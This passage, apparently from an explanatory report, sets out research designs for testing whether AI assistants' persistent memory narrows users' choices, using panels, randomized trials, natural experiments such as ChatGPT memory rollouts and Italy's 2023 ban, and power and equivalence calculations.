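Here *μ_t* is the panel's average at time *t*, *η_i* is how far person *i* usually lies above or below it, and *w_it* is how far she is from her own usual level this time. The researchers divide memory use in the same way and call its last part *v_it*. They then ask how this month's departures from normal depend on last month's:

*w_it = α w_i,t−1 + β v_i,t−1 + ε_it*

*v_it = γ v_i,t−1 + λ w_i,t−1 + u_it*

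Suppose Ruth usually takes 10 memory-based suggestions a month, and in March she takes 14. If *β* is −0.05, the model predicts that in April she will eat at 0.2 fewer kinds of restaurant than usual. The coefficient *λ* measures whether an unusually narrow March is followed by heavier use of memory in April. Without the personal intercepts, *β* could be negative even if nobody's behaviour ever changed, because some people might always rely on memory and always eat at few kinds of restaurant.

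In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) fitted a related model to ratings from 24 students who talked to a voice assistant with memory on ten days. After sessions in which the assistant seemed to remember them better than usual, students felt more comfortable disclosing personal matters in the next session. But earlier familiarity, enjoyment and disclosure also predicted how well the assistant seemed to remember them. Everyone had the same memory system, so the study could compare students' impressions of the assistant's memory but could not compare assistants with and without memory. The researchers used fixed effects because the version with random intercepts would have needed a larger sample.

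The answer can also depend on the measure. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. With a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. With a broader measure of social connection, the clear relationship was the reverse, and feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use. A study of memory could likewise find one direction with choice entropy and the other with a count of new restaurants.

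Even a consistent result would not establish causation. A busy spring could lead Ruth to rely on her assistant in March and to eat at fewer places in April, and April's narrowing would appear in the model as an effect of the assistant. Yearly surveys will also mostly miss the effect of suggestions if they change what people eat within a week.

The model can also miss slow narrowing, because it measures departures from a person's usual level and from the panel's average. If memory narrows everyone's choices at the same steady rate, the whole effect appears as a fall in *μ_t*. If memory narrowed Ruth's choices before the study began and they stayed that way, the effect is included in *η_i*, as if it were part of her character. In both cases *β* could be zero. A cross-lagged model suits effects that rise and fall from month to month, but an effect that builds up over years requires a comparison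 group.

### People who leave the study

Long panels lose many of their members. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and only 439 answered again about a year later. Almost 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, so most of the loss had nothing to do with AI. But people who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were less likely to return, with the odds about 37% lower for each standard deviation of intensity. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* reports that 979 of the 2,149 people in the 12-month loneliness study completed all four surveys.

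At the dropout rate Zhang and colleagues saw, a year-long trial would have to start with about 1,000 people per group to finish with 380. They adjusted their results with a selection model, which uses the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning and corrects for it. They acknowledge that this can't remove bias from things the survey didn't measure. For example, the correction would not help if people who like variety were more likely to leave and the survey hadn't asked about variety.

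People can stop using an assistant without leaving the study. In the same survey, 108 of the 439 people who returned had stopped using Character.AI, but they still answered questions about their lives. Someone who stops using her assistant can likewise keep sending her card statements, so researchers should ask her to stay in the study.

Dropout biases a randomized trial most when it depends on the treatment. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to an assistant with memory and 1,000 to one without it. After a year, 900 remain in the group without memory but only 800 in the group with it, because some people who like variety got tired of the same suggestions and left. Their departure alone would make the memory group's choices look narrower.

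Lee bounds, named after the economist David Lee, apply the best- and worst-case calculation from the Spotify example to dropout. The method assumes that memory causes some people to leave but never causes anyone to stay who would otherwise have left. The 800 people who stayed with memory would then also have stayed without it, while the 900 who stayed without memory include about 100 unidentified people who would have left with it.

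In this example, each value represents 100 people and is the number of kinds of restaurant among each person's last 20 meals. The values in the group without memory are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, which average 4. The memory group averages 3.25, so the simple difference is −0.75. If the 100 extra people in the group without memory ate at the most kinds of restaurant, removing the 6 lowers that group's average to 3.75, and the effect is −0.5. If they ate at the fewest, removing the 2 raises it to 4.25, and the effect is −1. For people who would have stayed in the study with or without memory, memory therefore reduced the average by 0.5 to 1 kinds of restaurant, before allowing for chance.

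The bounds widen quickly as the gap in dropout grows. If only 500 people had remained in the memory group, with the same average, the researchers would have to remove 400 of the 900. The effect could then lie anywhere from −1.55 to +0.05, and the researchers could no longer tell whether memory narrowed people's choices.

Equal dropout rates are reassuring but do not prove that the groups are still alike. In the DeepMind trial, about 10% of people left after the first session, and the rates did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.22). Kirk and colleagues also found no difference, with 91% of those who started reaching the final session. But people who like variety could leave the group with memory, while people who hate repeating themselves leave the group without it. The dropout rates could then match even though the remaining members differed, and the assumption behind Lee bounds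 would fail. Researchers can check for this by comparing how broad the choices of those who left each group were at the start. They can also offer a random sample of dropouts a generous payment for one last month of records.

### How being measured changes behaviour

If researchers ask Ruth every week how many kinds of restaurant she has visited, she may notice that the answer is usually one and book a table somewhere new. Random assignment doesn't fully solve this problem, even when both groups answer the same questions. People whose choices are narrowing have more to notice, so the questions may broaden choices more in the memory group than in the other group and hide part of the effect.

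Questions can also have the opposite effect. In the DeepMind trial, the first survey covered subjects such as hobbies and diet, and for many answers people rated whether the information was "central to who I am as a person". Someone may order Thai food more often after saying that her love of it is central to who she is. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated every week whether the chatbot seemed to remember them, which could have made those whose chatbot had no memory aware that they lacked the feature.

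A study's schedule can also create effects. Kirk and colleagues asked people each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Sadness rose over the month, but mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the chatbot.

Researchers can reduce these problems by relying on records that people produce anyway. Donated histories are especially useful if they date from before people heard of the study, because the study can't have changed their behaviour. Records collected after that are less natural. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) notes that the law and research ethics require panel members to know when researchers are observing them, but that people behave more naturally when they forget.

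Researchers can also randomize how often they ask the questions, to measure how much the questions change behavior. They could ask half of each group about restaurants every month and the other half only at the end, while collecting card statements from everyone. Suppose the statements show that, among people whose assistant has memory, those asked monthly ate at a wider range of restaurants than those asked once. If that gap is smaller or absent among people whose assistant has no memory, the monthly questions masked some of the narrowing.

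## Natural experiments from platform changes

On 10 April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a person's past chats instead of only a list of saved entries. Neowin's *ChatGPT gets big memory upgrade* (2025) reported that paying subscribers would get the feature everywhere except the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. This created a natural experiment, because for a while ChatGPT could draw on more of an American subscriber's past chats than a British one's, for reasons unrelated to either person's preferences. Such an experiment can include millions of people, far more than a panel, but researchers can't choose who gets the feature or what else changes at the same time.

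### Difference-in-differences

Suppose researchers have card statements from American and British subscribers, and calculate the average effective number of kinds of restaurant before and after April 2025:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans (new memory) | 4.4 | 4.0 | −0.4 |
| Britons (no new memory) | 4.9 | 4.7 | −0.2 |

As in the panel example, subtracting one change from the other gives the estimated effect of memory, here −0.2.

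The estimate is right only if the Americans would also have lost 0.2 without the feature. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, and nobody can check it directly. If restaurant prices rose that spring in America but not in Britain, the estimate would include the effect of that increase.

Whether the assumption holds also depends on the scale. Suppose one group starts at 5 kinds of restaurant and another at 3, and a recession cuts everyone's breadth by 10%. The first group loses 0.5 and the second 0.3, so the method gives an effect of −0.2 where none exists. In percentages, the difference is zero. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, and look for groups that start at similar levels.

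An event study partly tests the assumption by estimating the gap between the groups in every week:

*B_it = a_i + c_t + Σ β_k E_i K_kt + e_it*

*B_it*, *a_i* and *c_t* have the same meaning as in the fixed-effects model for panels, with *t* counted in weeks. *E_i* is 1 for people in the exposed group, and *K_kt* is 1 when week *t* is *k* weeks from the change. Each *β_k* measures how much the gap between the groups differs from the gap in the last week before the change. If the gap was already widening in March, a feature introduced in April can't have started the widening. The values for weeks after the change show whether the effect was immediate or built up.

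### When people get a feature at different times

Companies often release a feature to paying users first and free users later. Suppose subscribers get memory in April and free users get it in June. Memory removes 0.1 kinds of restaurant for every month a person has it, and nothing else changes:

| | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Free users | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

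Between March and May, subscribers lose 0.1 and free users lose nothing, so difference-in-differences correctly gives −0.1. Between May and July, free users get memory and lose 0.1, but subscribers lose 0.2 because the effect on them is still growing. If the researcher uses subscribers as the comparison group for this period, memory seems to have broadened free users' choices by 0.1. The usual regression, with fixed effects for groups and months, averages the two comparisons and gives an estimate of zero.

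*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) cites this kind of bias as a reason to study a sudden ban on ChatGPT instead of its gradual adoption. Researchers who study a gradual rollout can avoid the bias by using only people who don't have the feature yet as the comparison group. In this example, they would have to stop in June, when the last people in that group get memory. That makes slow narrowing hard to study, because companies rarely make a large group wait a year for a feature.

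### Breaks in level or slope

If a change reaches everyone on the same day, there is no unexposed group. Researchers can then only compare the trend after the change with the trend before it:

*D_t = a + b t + c J_t + d (t − T) J_t + e_t*

Here *D_t* is diversity at time *t*, *T* is the date of the change, and *J_t* is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. The coefficient *b* is the slope before the change, *c* is the immediate jump, and *d* is the change in slope. If diversity falls by 0.01 a month before an update and by 0.03 a month after it, *d* is −0.02. If there is no immediate jump, diversity is 0.12 below the old trend six months after the update.

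The method relies on most other influences being gradual. For instance, people's growing familiarity with chatbots may reduce the breadth of their choices throughout the year, but it's unlikely to change the trend on one particular day.

### The WildChat study

Qiu and colleagues looked for such breaks in WildChat, a year of records from a site that gave access to OpenAI's models, with 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users. During the year, the site replaced its models with newer versions. The researchers suspected a loop in which models learn from people's messages and people absorb ideas from the models, so that ideas become less diverse with each round. If so, the diversity of concepts in people's messages should turn downwards when a newer version arrives.

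Three switches had enough data to test this, two between versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and one between versions of GPT-4. The main measure was the lineage diversity of concepts about morality, politics or religion, which scores how far apart the concepts lie in a tree of related ideas. The trend in this measure turned downwards at all three switches, and each change was statistically significant. The paper's abstract describes "sudden but sustained drops", but the method tests for a change in slope, which could occur without any immediate drop.

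The researchers repeated the analysis with five other combinations of measure and data. The earlier GPT-3.5 break was significant in all six versions, but the later one was significant in only two. Topic entropy, which is choice entropy applied to topics, actually rose at the later break, though not significantly.

The trends over the whole year also conflict. On the main measure, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the two models for different tasks, but they doubt that this explains the large difference in concepts about values.

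These results pool everyone's messages, so they don't show that any individual narrowed. Users averaged only five conversations each, so most had too few to measure a personal trend.

A separate regression, limited to the most active 1% of users, estimated how much a person's diversity changed with each further update, controlling for the person's usual level, the date, the language and several features of the conversations. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant: those for topic entropy and for how much a person's conversations differed in topic. The estimate for the main measure, based on 181 users, was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The six estimates use overlapping messages from many of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

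In the appendix, the researchers also explored whether diversity changes as people use the models more. It tended to fall among heavy users and rise among light users. The researchers suspect that people who get less out of the models stop using them early, and that newcomers discover more uses over time. As in Hicke and Tomlinson's analysis of WildChat, several people who share an internet address can also look like one user.

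### What else changes with a new model

A new version of a model may, for example, write longer answers, refuse different requests or make fewer errors in code, and people may change what they ask as a result. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity fell after the switches. A useful check would be to give the old and new versions the same prompts. If the new version's answers were just as varied, the suspected loop would be a less likely explanation.

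The mix of users can also shift on the day of a switch. If a better model attracts 500 programmers to a site where 1,000 people discuss many topics, pooled diversity may fall even though nobody's interests have changed. Following the same people removes this problem. The regression on active users also tested for a lasting change, which a brief rush to try the new version would not produce.

But the same people can bring different tasks after a change. Ruth might start using the new version for her work spreadsheets and ask a friend, rather than the assistant, about restaurants. Her messages would then cover fewer subjects, even if she ate at as many different restaurants as before.

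The study also has only three dates. More conversations make each break easier to measure, but they don't make it less likely that something else happened in the same weeks. One of the GPT-3.5 versions was released in June 2023, when many students were finishing their courses, so their questions were probably changing anyway. Researchers can test for this by looking for breaks on dates when no model changed. If they find many, the breaks at the real switches are only weak evidence that the new model caused them.

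Even if the loop is real, it differs from the one suspected in persistent memory, because a model that learns from everyone's messages would mainly make people more alike, while an assistant's memory learns from one person. The site reached the models through OpenAI's API, not through the ChatGPT app, where OpenAI later introduced memory.

Model updates confound studies of memory. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) have 16 entries for 29 September 2026, covering subscriptions, agents, shared documents and other features. Eight days later, ChatGPT began switching to GPT-6 and an interface that can add diagrams and interactive tools to its answers. If people's choices narrowed that autumn, researchers couldn't tell from a break in the trend which change was responsible. As in a holdout, a comparison group would help only if it received every change except the one being studied.

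Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could avoid these problems with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's output for randomly chosen people. To study memory, an extension might open every new ChatGPT conversation for half the participants as a temporary chat, which doesn't use memory.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

A ban is a natural experiment in taking an assistant away from its users. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy on 31 March 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data, and restored access on 28 April. Everyone in Italy was supposed to lose the assistant at the same time, regardless of their opinion of it.

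Bonabi and colleagues studied the ban's effect using data on 88,022 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers in Italy with similar ones in France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four weeks during it and four weeks after. During the ban, the Italians' combined output of new projects, code changes and proposed changes was 6.4% lower relative to the other developers. They also started using 8.4% fewer new programming languages.

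The figure for languages is the study's closest measure of breadth, and it suggests that ChatGPT had been helping developers use new languages. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 17% to a rise of 1%. The measure also counts only languages a developer had never used before, so it would miss someone who stopped using four of the five languages she already knew.

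In the event study, no week before the ban differed significantly from the last one, which Bonabi and colleagues take as support for parallel trends. But the weekly estimates for new languages ranged from 12% below that last week to 16% above it. A test this noisy could easily miss a trend as large as the reported effect. The Italians' output was about 6% higher in the first two weeks than in the last week before the ban. If the comparison uses only the four weeks just before the ban, a simple average of the weekly estimates gives a fall of about 4%, not 6.4%.

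Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, reached a different result with more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it and found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced users became more productive, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. The newest quarter of users in Bonabi and colleagues' study, however, produced 15.2% less.

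The different time spans can't fully explain this, because Bonabi and colleagues found output about 8% lower in the first week of the ban. The studies also used different comparison countries and definitions of inexperience. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether someone was active on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted contributions.

An earlier version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), found a third pattern in a sample of about 8,000 users. Among those who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a finished piece of software fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

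### Circumvention and partial uptake

Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make someone appear to be in another country. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9% over the first working week. The number of people using ordinary Tor connections hardly changed. Bolici, Varone and Diana (2024), in *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, analysed 15,005 posts on X and found people helping one another get around the ban. Google searches for "pizzagpt", a substitute made for Italians, also rose.

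The measured effect is smaller if some people get around the ban, or if many never used the assistant for the choice in question. Suppose 20% of Italians had been asking ChatGPT where to eat, and a quarter of them got around the ban. The ban then affected 15% of the population. If losing ChatGPT changed each of these people's breadth by 0.4 kinds of restaurant, the national average would change by only 0.06. Dividing 0.06 by the 15% affected, as in a holdout where some people switch memory off, recovers the 0.4, but this estimate applies only to those who lost access. The people who relied most on ChatGPT were probably the most likely to get around the ban, and the effect on them could be different.

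Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit the problem by analysing only the first week, when they thought few people would have a VPN. Their results were similar. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day of the ban, so circumvention may not have been much rarer that week.

People could also turn to substitutes. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper says that Bard and Claude remained accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues say that neither had launched in Italy and give later European launch dates for both. GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for writing code, was still available. Bonabi and colleagues found similar effects for programming languages that Copilot fully supported and those it didn't, which suggests that few developers switched to it.

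The ban may also have had effects of its own. The 2023 paper suggests that people released less software because they were busy looking for a way around the block. Ruth might likewise spend the first week of a ban trying to restore her assistant and eat at the nearest familiar place, so her choices would narrow for reasons unrelated to the assistant's earlier suggestions.

### What a ban could reveal about breadth

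Researchers with records of meals or purchases could use a ban to test whether people choose more widely without an assistant. This would measure the effect of the whole assistant, not of its memory. ChatGPT had no persistent memory in spring 2023, so the Italian ban can't provide evidence about memory. The four-week ban would also cover only eight of Ruth's restaurant meals.

A ban is also poorly suited to detecting lasting change, because if people's habits stay narrow after they lose the assistant, it will appear to have had no effect. A ban on only the assistant's memory would isolate how memory affects its current output.

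In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews*, Gu and Spann (2025) used the Italian ban to study how many reviews consumers write. Reviews can be a misleading record of where people go during a ban, because ChatGPT can also help people write them. Someone could visit just as many restaurants but review fewer.

### When people received memory

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), an announcement the company later updated, gives the first four dates in the table. The entries for the other two changes come from Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* (2026) and Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. Plus and Pro are paid plans for individuals.

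| Date | Change in ChatGPT | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2024 | Test of saved memories | A small share of free and Plus users |
| 5 September 2024 | Saved memories | Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise users |
| 10 April 2025 | Memory of all past chats | Plus and Pro users, except in the UK and most of Europe |
| 3 June 2025 | A lighter version with short-term continuity | Free users |
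| January 2026 | Better recall of old chats | Plus and Pro users |
| June 2026 | A profile written in the background | Plus and Pro users in the US first, free users later |

The defaults also differed by region. The Decoder (2025) reported that the June 2025 feature came on automatically outside Europe for anyone with memory turned on, while people in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland would see a prompt first. Neowin (2025) told free users in those countries to turn it on in their settings.

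Other companies also released memory in stages. Anthropic introduced it to Claude's Team and Enterprise customers in September 2025 and to paying individuals in October. Google began letting Gemini use past chats by default in August 2025, starting in selected countries.

### Which rollouts could support a study

The February 2024 test could be the best of these natural experiments if OpenAI chose the users at random, but it didn't say in its announcement whether it did. Free users outside the test apparently didn't get memory until September, so one group of free users may have had it for almost seven months while the other didn't. Only OpenAI knows who was in the test. It could compare the variety of the two groups' requests, or ask both groups for purchase records from that year.

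The April 2025 rollout is the most promising natural experiment for outsiders. According to AiNews' *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Memory for More Personalized Conversations*, OpenAI attributed the regional delay to additional regulatory reviews, which are unrelated to users' eating habits. The feature could also immediately draw on old chats, so long-standing users didn't start with an empty memory. But the clean comparison lasted less than eight weeks, because even free users in Europe could turn the feature on from June. If memory reduced breadth by 1% a month, the gap would be only about 2% by then.

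A longer comparison would use the June 2025 defaults. Suppose that a year later, 85% of free users have memory on in the region where it came on automatically, but only 35% do in the region where people had to choose it. If breadth has fallen by 0.10 more in the first region, dividing by the difference of 50 percentage points gives an effect of −0.20. This is the average effect on people who have memory only because it was the default. The estimate assumes that nothing else made breadth change differently in the two regions, which becomes less plausible over time. OpenAI has held back other features from the countries where memory was off by default, including the always-on agents it released to Pro users in September 2026.

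Having millions of users doesn't solve this problem, because the comparison is still between two regions. Researchers can repeat the analysis with one country left out at a time, or pretend that the rollout happened a year earlier, as Kreitmeir and Raschky did for the Italian ban. Researchers can also compare people within one country. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that Italian companies more exposed to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by about 9% during the ban. To study memory, researchers could compare people with hundreds of old chats, who are more exposed to the change, with people who have few. If the gap between the two groups widened in America after 10 April but not in Britain, a national event such as a price rise would be a less likely cause.

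The other rollouts are weaker natural experiments. Comparing paid with free users, or Anthropic's business customers with individuals, means comparing people who use assistants for different purposes. The January 2026 upgrade to ChatGPT's recall arrived around the same time as new personality settings, so their effects are hard to separate. The June 2026 profile reached paying Americans first, but it replaced an existing memory, so researchers can use it to measure only the effect of improving memory, not of introducing it.

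A study of the April 2025 rollout would need each person's country, plan, memory settings and number of old chats, and several months of their choices from before and after the change. OpenAI has the first four, and banks and shops have records of many of the choices. Outside researchers could recruit a panel now and ask members to donate old chat histories and card statements, since both can go back to 2025. But people may not remember when they changed their settings. In studies of more recent changes, researchers should also ask about second accounts, because ChatGPT's mobile apps now let people switch between two accounts with separate memories.

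### People who switch memory off

As in a holdout, people who switched memory off after the rollout should stay in the group their country and plan put them in.

People who had opted out of memory before the April 2025 rollout can serve as a further comparison, because OpenAI kept the new feature off for them, so the rollout should not have affected them directly. Suppose that among subscribers with memory on, Americans lose 0.20 more kinds of restaurant than Britons, while among those with memory off, Americans lose 0.05 more. The feature can't have caused the second gap. If whatever did cause it affected both groups equally, subtracting the second gap from the first leaves a loss of 0.15 kinds of restaurant due to the feature.

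## What evidence would show that memory narrows choices

The claim to test is that, over a set period, using persistent memory lowers people's breadth below what it would have been with the same assistant without memory. For restaurant meals over one year, the quantity to estimate is

*τ = average of (H with memory in use − H without it)*

where *H* is the choice entropy of one person's meals at the end of the year, and the average covers everyone in the study. The claim is true for that year if *τ* is below zero.

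The claim that memory narrows choices can be true even if nobody's choices narrow over time. Suppose average entropy, a measure of breadth, rises from 1.45 to 1.55 without memory and stays at 1.45 with it. Memory has then lowered breadth by 0.10 by preventing that rise. The claim concerns one assistant and one kind of choice, so a result for restaurants would be weak evidence about news.

### A one-year study

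A company could test the claim on users who have eaten out at least twice a week for the past three months and sometimes ask its assistant where to go. It would randomly assign them to one of three groups from the holdout design: memory recorded but unused, memory used, or memory used with an instruction to include unfamiliar options. Everything else about the assistant, including its updates, would be the same for everyone.

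| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Three months before assignment | Researchers measure everyone's starting breadth from card statements |
| Months 1 to 12 | Each group uses its own version of the assistant |
| Months 10 to 12 | Researchers take the main measurement |
| Next two weeks | The company turns memory off for everyone, and researchers ignore the choices people make |
| Following three months | Washout: researchers measure breadth again, and everyone picks ten restaurants from the same printed list |

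The main measure is the choice entropy of 20 meals drawn at random from all the meals a person ate in months 10 to 12, including those chosen without the assistant. This is averaged over many draws. Researchers would also measure the breadth of the meals the assistant offered, those people accepted and those they chose unaided, as well as how similar different people's choices were.

Six months would be enough to detect a fast effect, but detecting a slow one takes the full year. If memory lowers breadth by 1% a month, the gap in entropy averages 0.045 in months 4 to 6 and 0.105 in months 10 to 12.

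With so many outcomes, one of them may well show narrowing by chance. The researchers should therefore preregister the study by publishing their plan before they assign anyone. The plan should name the main measure, the list of restaurant kinds, the dates, the smallest effect that would matter and how the analysis will handle people who leave. The researchers can change the plan later if they disclose the change. Akbulut and colleagues preregistered the DeepMind trial, later replaced several planned analyses with a single model, and explained the change in a footnote.

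They also ran a two-day pilot with 119 people, in which the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations. They corrected this in every group's instructions before the trial began. A pilot of the restaurant study could catch similar faults and give a better estimate of how many people the study needs.

### How many people it needs

Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula for the number of people per group:

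*n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome across people, and *δ* is the difference the study should be able to detect. We set *z₁* to 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level and *z₂* to 1.28 for 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference of *δ*. With a standard deviation of 0.48 and a difference of 0.05 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural), the formula gives about 1,940 people per group.

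Measuring everyone's breadth beforehand reduces this number, because starting breadth predicts part of the final result. Researchers can include it in a regression:

*H_i(end) = a + τ M_i + b H_i(start) + e_i*

*M_i* is 1 if person *i* has memory in use and 0 if not. The required number of people per group is then multiplied by 1 − *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between starting and final breadth. If *ρ* is 0.6, the study needs about 1,240 people per group. Comparing each group's average change would instead multiply the original number by 2 − 2*ρ*, bringing it to about 1,550 per group.

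If only 70% of people provide usable data at the end, the company must start with about 1,770 people per group, or 5,310 across all three. The missing 30% would include people who leave and people who no longer eat out often enough to have 20 meals.

The significance level and power are conventions. The other four inputs are assumptions, and the required number is sensitive to each:

| Input | Assumed value | Alternative | People per group with the alternative |
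|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.48 | 0.60 | 2,770 |
| Smallest effect of interest | 0.05 | 0.025 | 7,080 |
| Correlation with starting breadth | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2,080 |
| Share of people with usable data | 70% | 37% | 3,350 |

The standard deviation comes from the podcast experiment by Holtz and colleagues. It measures how much category entropy varied among people who streamed at least one podcast in two weeks, many of whom streamed only one, so it could be quite wrong for three months of meals.

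A correlation of 0.6 is optimistic. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 correlations between starting and later scores in 20 clinical trials. The correlations averaged 0.50, the middle half lay between 0.41 and 0.60, and they were lower over longer gaps. Those scores came from patients' answers about matters such as pain and quality of life. The Spotify study of music diversity is a closer match, and its correlation after a year was 0.56.

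The 70% is a guess. The alternative, 37%, is the share of Character.AI users who answered a second survey about a year after the first.

Choosing the smallest effect of interest requires a judgement about what matters. A fall of 0.05 means about 5% fewer effective kinds of restaurant. In Ruth's first 20 meals, replacing one of the three Mexican meals with a Thai one would cause a fall that large. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, advise against relying on conventional labels such as "small" and "medium", and mention surveying experts or the people affected as one alternative. The company could ask users beforehand how large a loss of variety they would want to know about.

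If 40% of memory's effect lasts through the washout period, detecting that part takes about six times as many people as detecting the full effect with the same statistical power.

### What the possible results would mean

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| The assistant offers fewer kinds of restaurant with memory, but people's choices are equally broad | Memory narrows the offers, and people choose as widely as before |
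| Choices are narrower with memory, but the gap closes in the washout | Memory has a current-output effect |
| Choices are narrower with memory, and part of the gap remains after the washout | Memory has caused a lasting change |
| Breadth falls equally in every group | Something the groups share caused the fall |
| People with memory choose more alike, but each person's breadth is the same as without memory | Memory causes convergence without narrowing |

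The first result is a real possibility. Tan and colleagues found that models gave less varied answers with memory, even after simple adjustments to how the models generated answers. Their study did not cover what people chose. In the catalogue test by Matz and colleagues, personalizing the order of titles made no detectable difference to the breadth of people's choices.

If breadth falls equally in every group, the assistant could still be responsible, because everyone in the study used it. To check, the company would need another group that doesn't use the assistant.

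A result can fit one of these patterns for the wrong reason. The table lists the main confounds and how researchers could recognize them:

| Confound | Observation that would expose it |
|---|---|
| People made fewer choices | The gap shrinks when researchers compare equal numbers of meals |
| The categories changed | The trend disappears when researchers sort every meal by the same list |
| People settle into habits anyway | Breadth falls just as much without memory |
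| Researchers recruited people during an unusually broad month | Breadth drops in every group right after recruitment |
| People with narrow tastes chose to use memory | The groups differed before anyone had memory |
| People who like variety left | Those who left the memory group had broader tastes at the start than those who left the other group |
| The assistant had instructions to personalize | A gap appears in the first session, before there are any memories |
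| The memory's length mattered more than its content | An equally long memory without any tastes has the same effect |
| A new model arrived | Breadth changes on the same date in every group |
| Survey questions changed behaviour | People who answer every month choose differently from people who answer once |
| People without memory got it from another assistant | The gap is larger among people who used no other assistant before the study |

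Random assignment controls for habits, unusual months, self-selection and new models, as long as both groups get the same updates. The other confounds can affect even a randomized study.

The length of the memory matters. In tests by Cahyono, a long memory without the note about brevity raised the share of Gemini's answers that omitted a critical fact from 16% to 40%. A year of notes could therefore reduce the number of options an assistant mentions even if none of the notes concerned food, and this would still be an effect of memory.

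### How to support a null result

Suppose a smaller study ends with 200 people per group, and average entropy is 0.05 lower with memory. If the other assumptions hold, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.125 to +0.025. The interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant. But its lower end corresponds to a 12% loss of effective kinds, so the study can't show that memory is harmless.

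Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and in almost all of them that conclusion was based on a non-significant result. He recommends testing whether the effect is small enough to ignore. The researcher sets bounds in advance, here −0.05 and +0.05, and runs one test against each. If both tests rule out effects beyond the bounds, the researcher can treat the effect as practically zero. Equivalently, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between the bounds.

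Isager and Fitzgerald recommend a three-sided version that can also show that an effect is large enough to matter:

| Position of the interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The 95% interval lies entirely below −0.05 | Memory lowers breadth by a meaningful amount |
| The 90% interval lies entirely between −0.05 and +0.05 | The effect is practically zero |
| The 95% interval lies entirely above +0.05 | Memory raises breadth by a meaningful amount |
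| Anything else | The size of the effect remains uncertain |

With 1,240 people per group at the end, the 90% interval extends about 0.025 either side of the estimate and the 95% interval about 0.03. An estimate of −0.01 would count as practically zero. An estimate of −0.06 would show that memory lowers breadth, because its 95% interval, −0.09 to −0.03, excludes zero, but the effect might still be smaller than 0.05. The study would have a 90% chance of showing that the effect exceeds 0.05 only if the true effect were about 0.10.

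An equivalence test needs only slightly more people than an ordinary test, about 1,820 per group at the start instead of 1,770 by Lakens's formula. This assumes the true effect is exactly zero. If the effect is −0.02, the study is much more likely to end without a clear answer.

A null result applies only to the period studied. If memory lowers breadth by 1% a month, a large one-month study would correctly find that the effect is practically zero. Even after twelve months, researchers should check whether the gap is still growing. If the gap is 0, −0.01, −0.02 and −0.03 in successive quarters, the last figure is still within the bounds for a practically zero effect, but at that rate the gap would reach −0.05 halfway through the second year.

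Researchers must also show that the study could have found an effect. They should use company logs to confirm that people asked about restaurants and that the software retrieved their restaurant notes. In the DeepMind trial, people rated the chatbot with memory as clearly more personalized than the control (d = 0.67), which shows that they noticed a difference but not that the suggestions changed. Researchers can test their analysis by copying the records, replacing a few of each person's meals with that person's favourite, and checking that the analysis detects the change.

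Researchers should also check whether final breadth varies more from person to person in the memory group than in the other group. If it does, memory may have narrowed some people's choices and broadened others'.

### Whether narrowing is harmful

If the study finds that memory lowers breadth by 0.10, we can't tell from that alone whether Ruth is worse off. The assistant may have stopped sending her to places she wouldn't enjoy, or saved her half an hour of searching each week. It may also have kept her from restaurants she would have loved. Entropy can fall by the same amount in each case.

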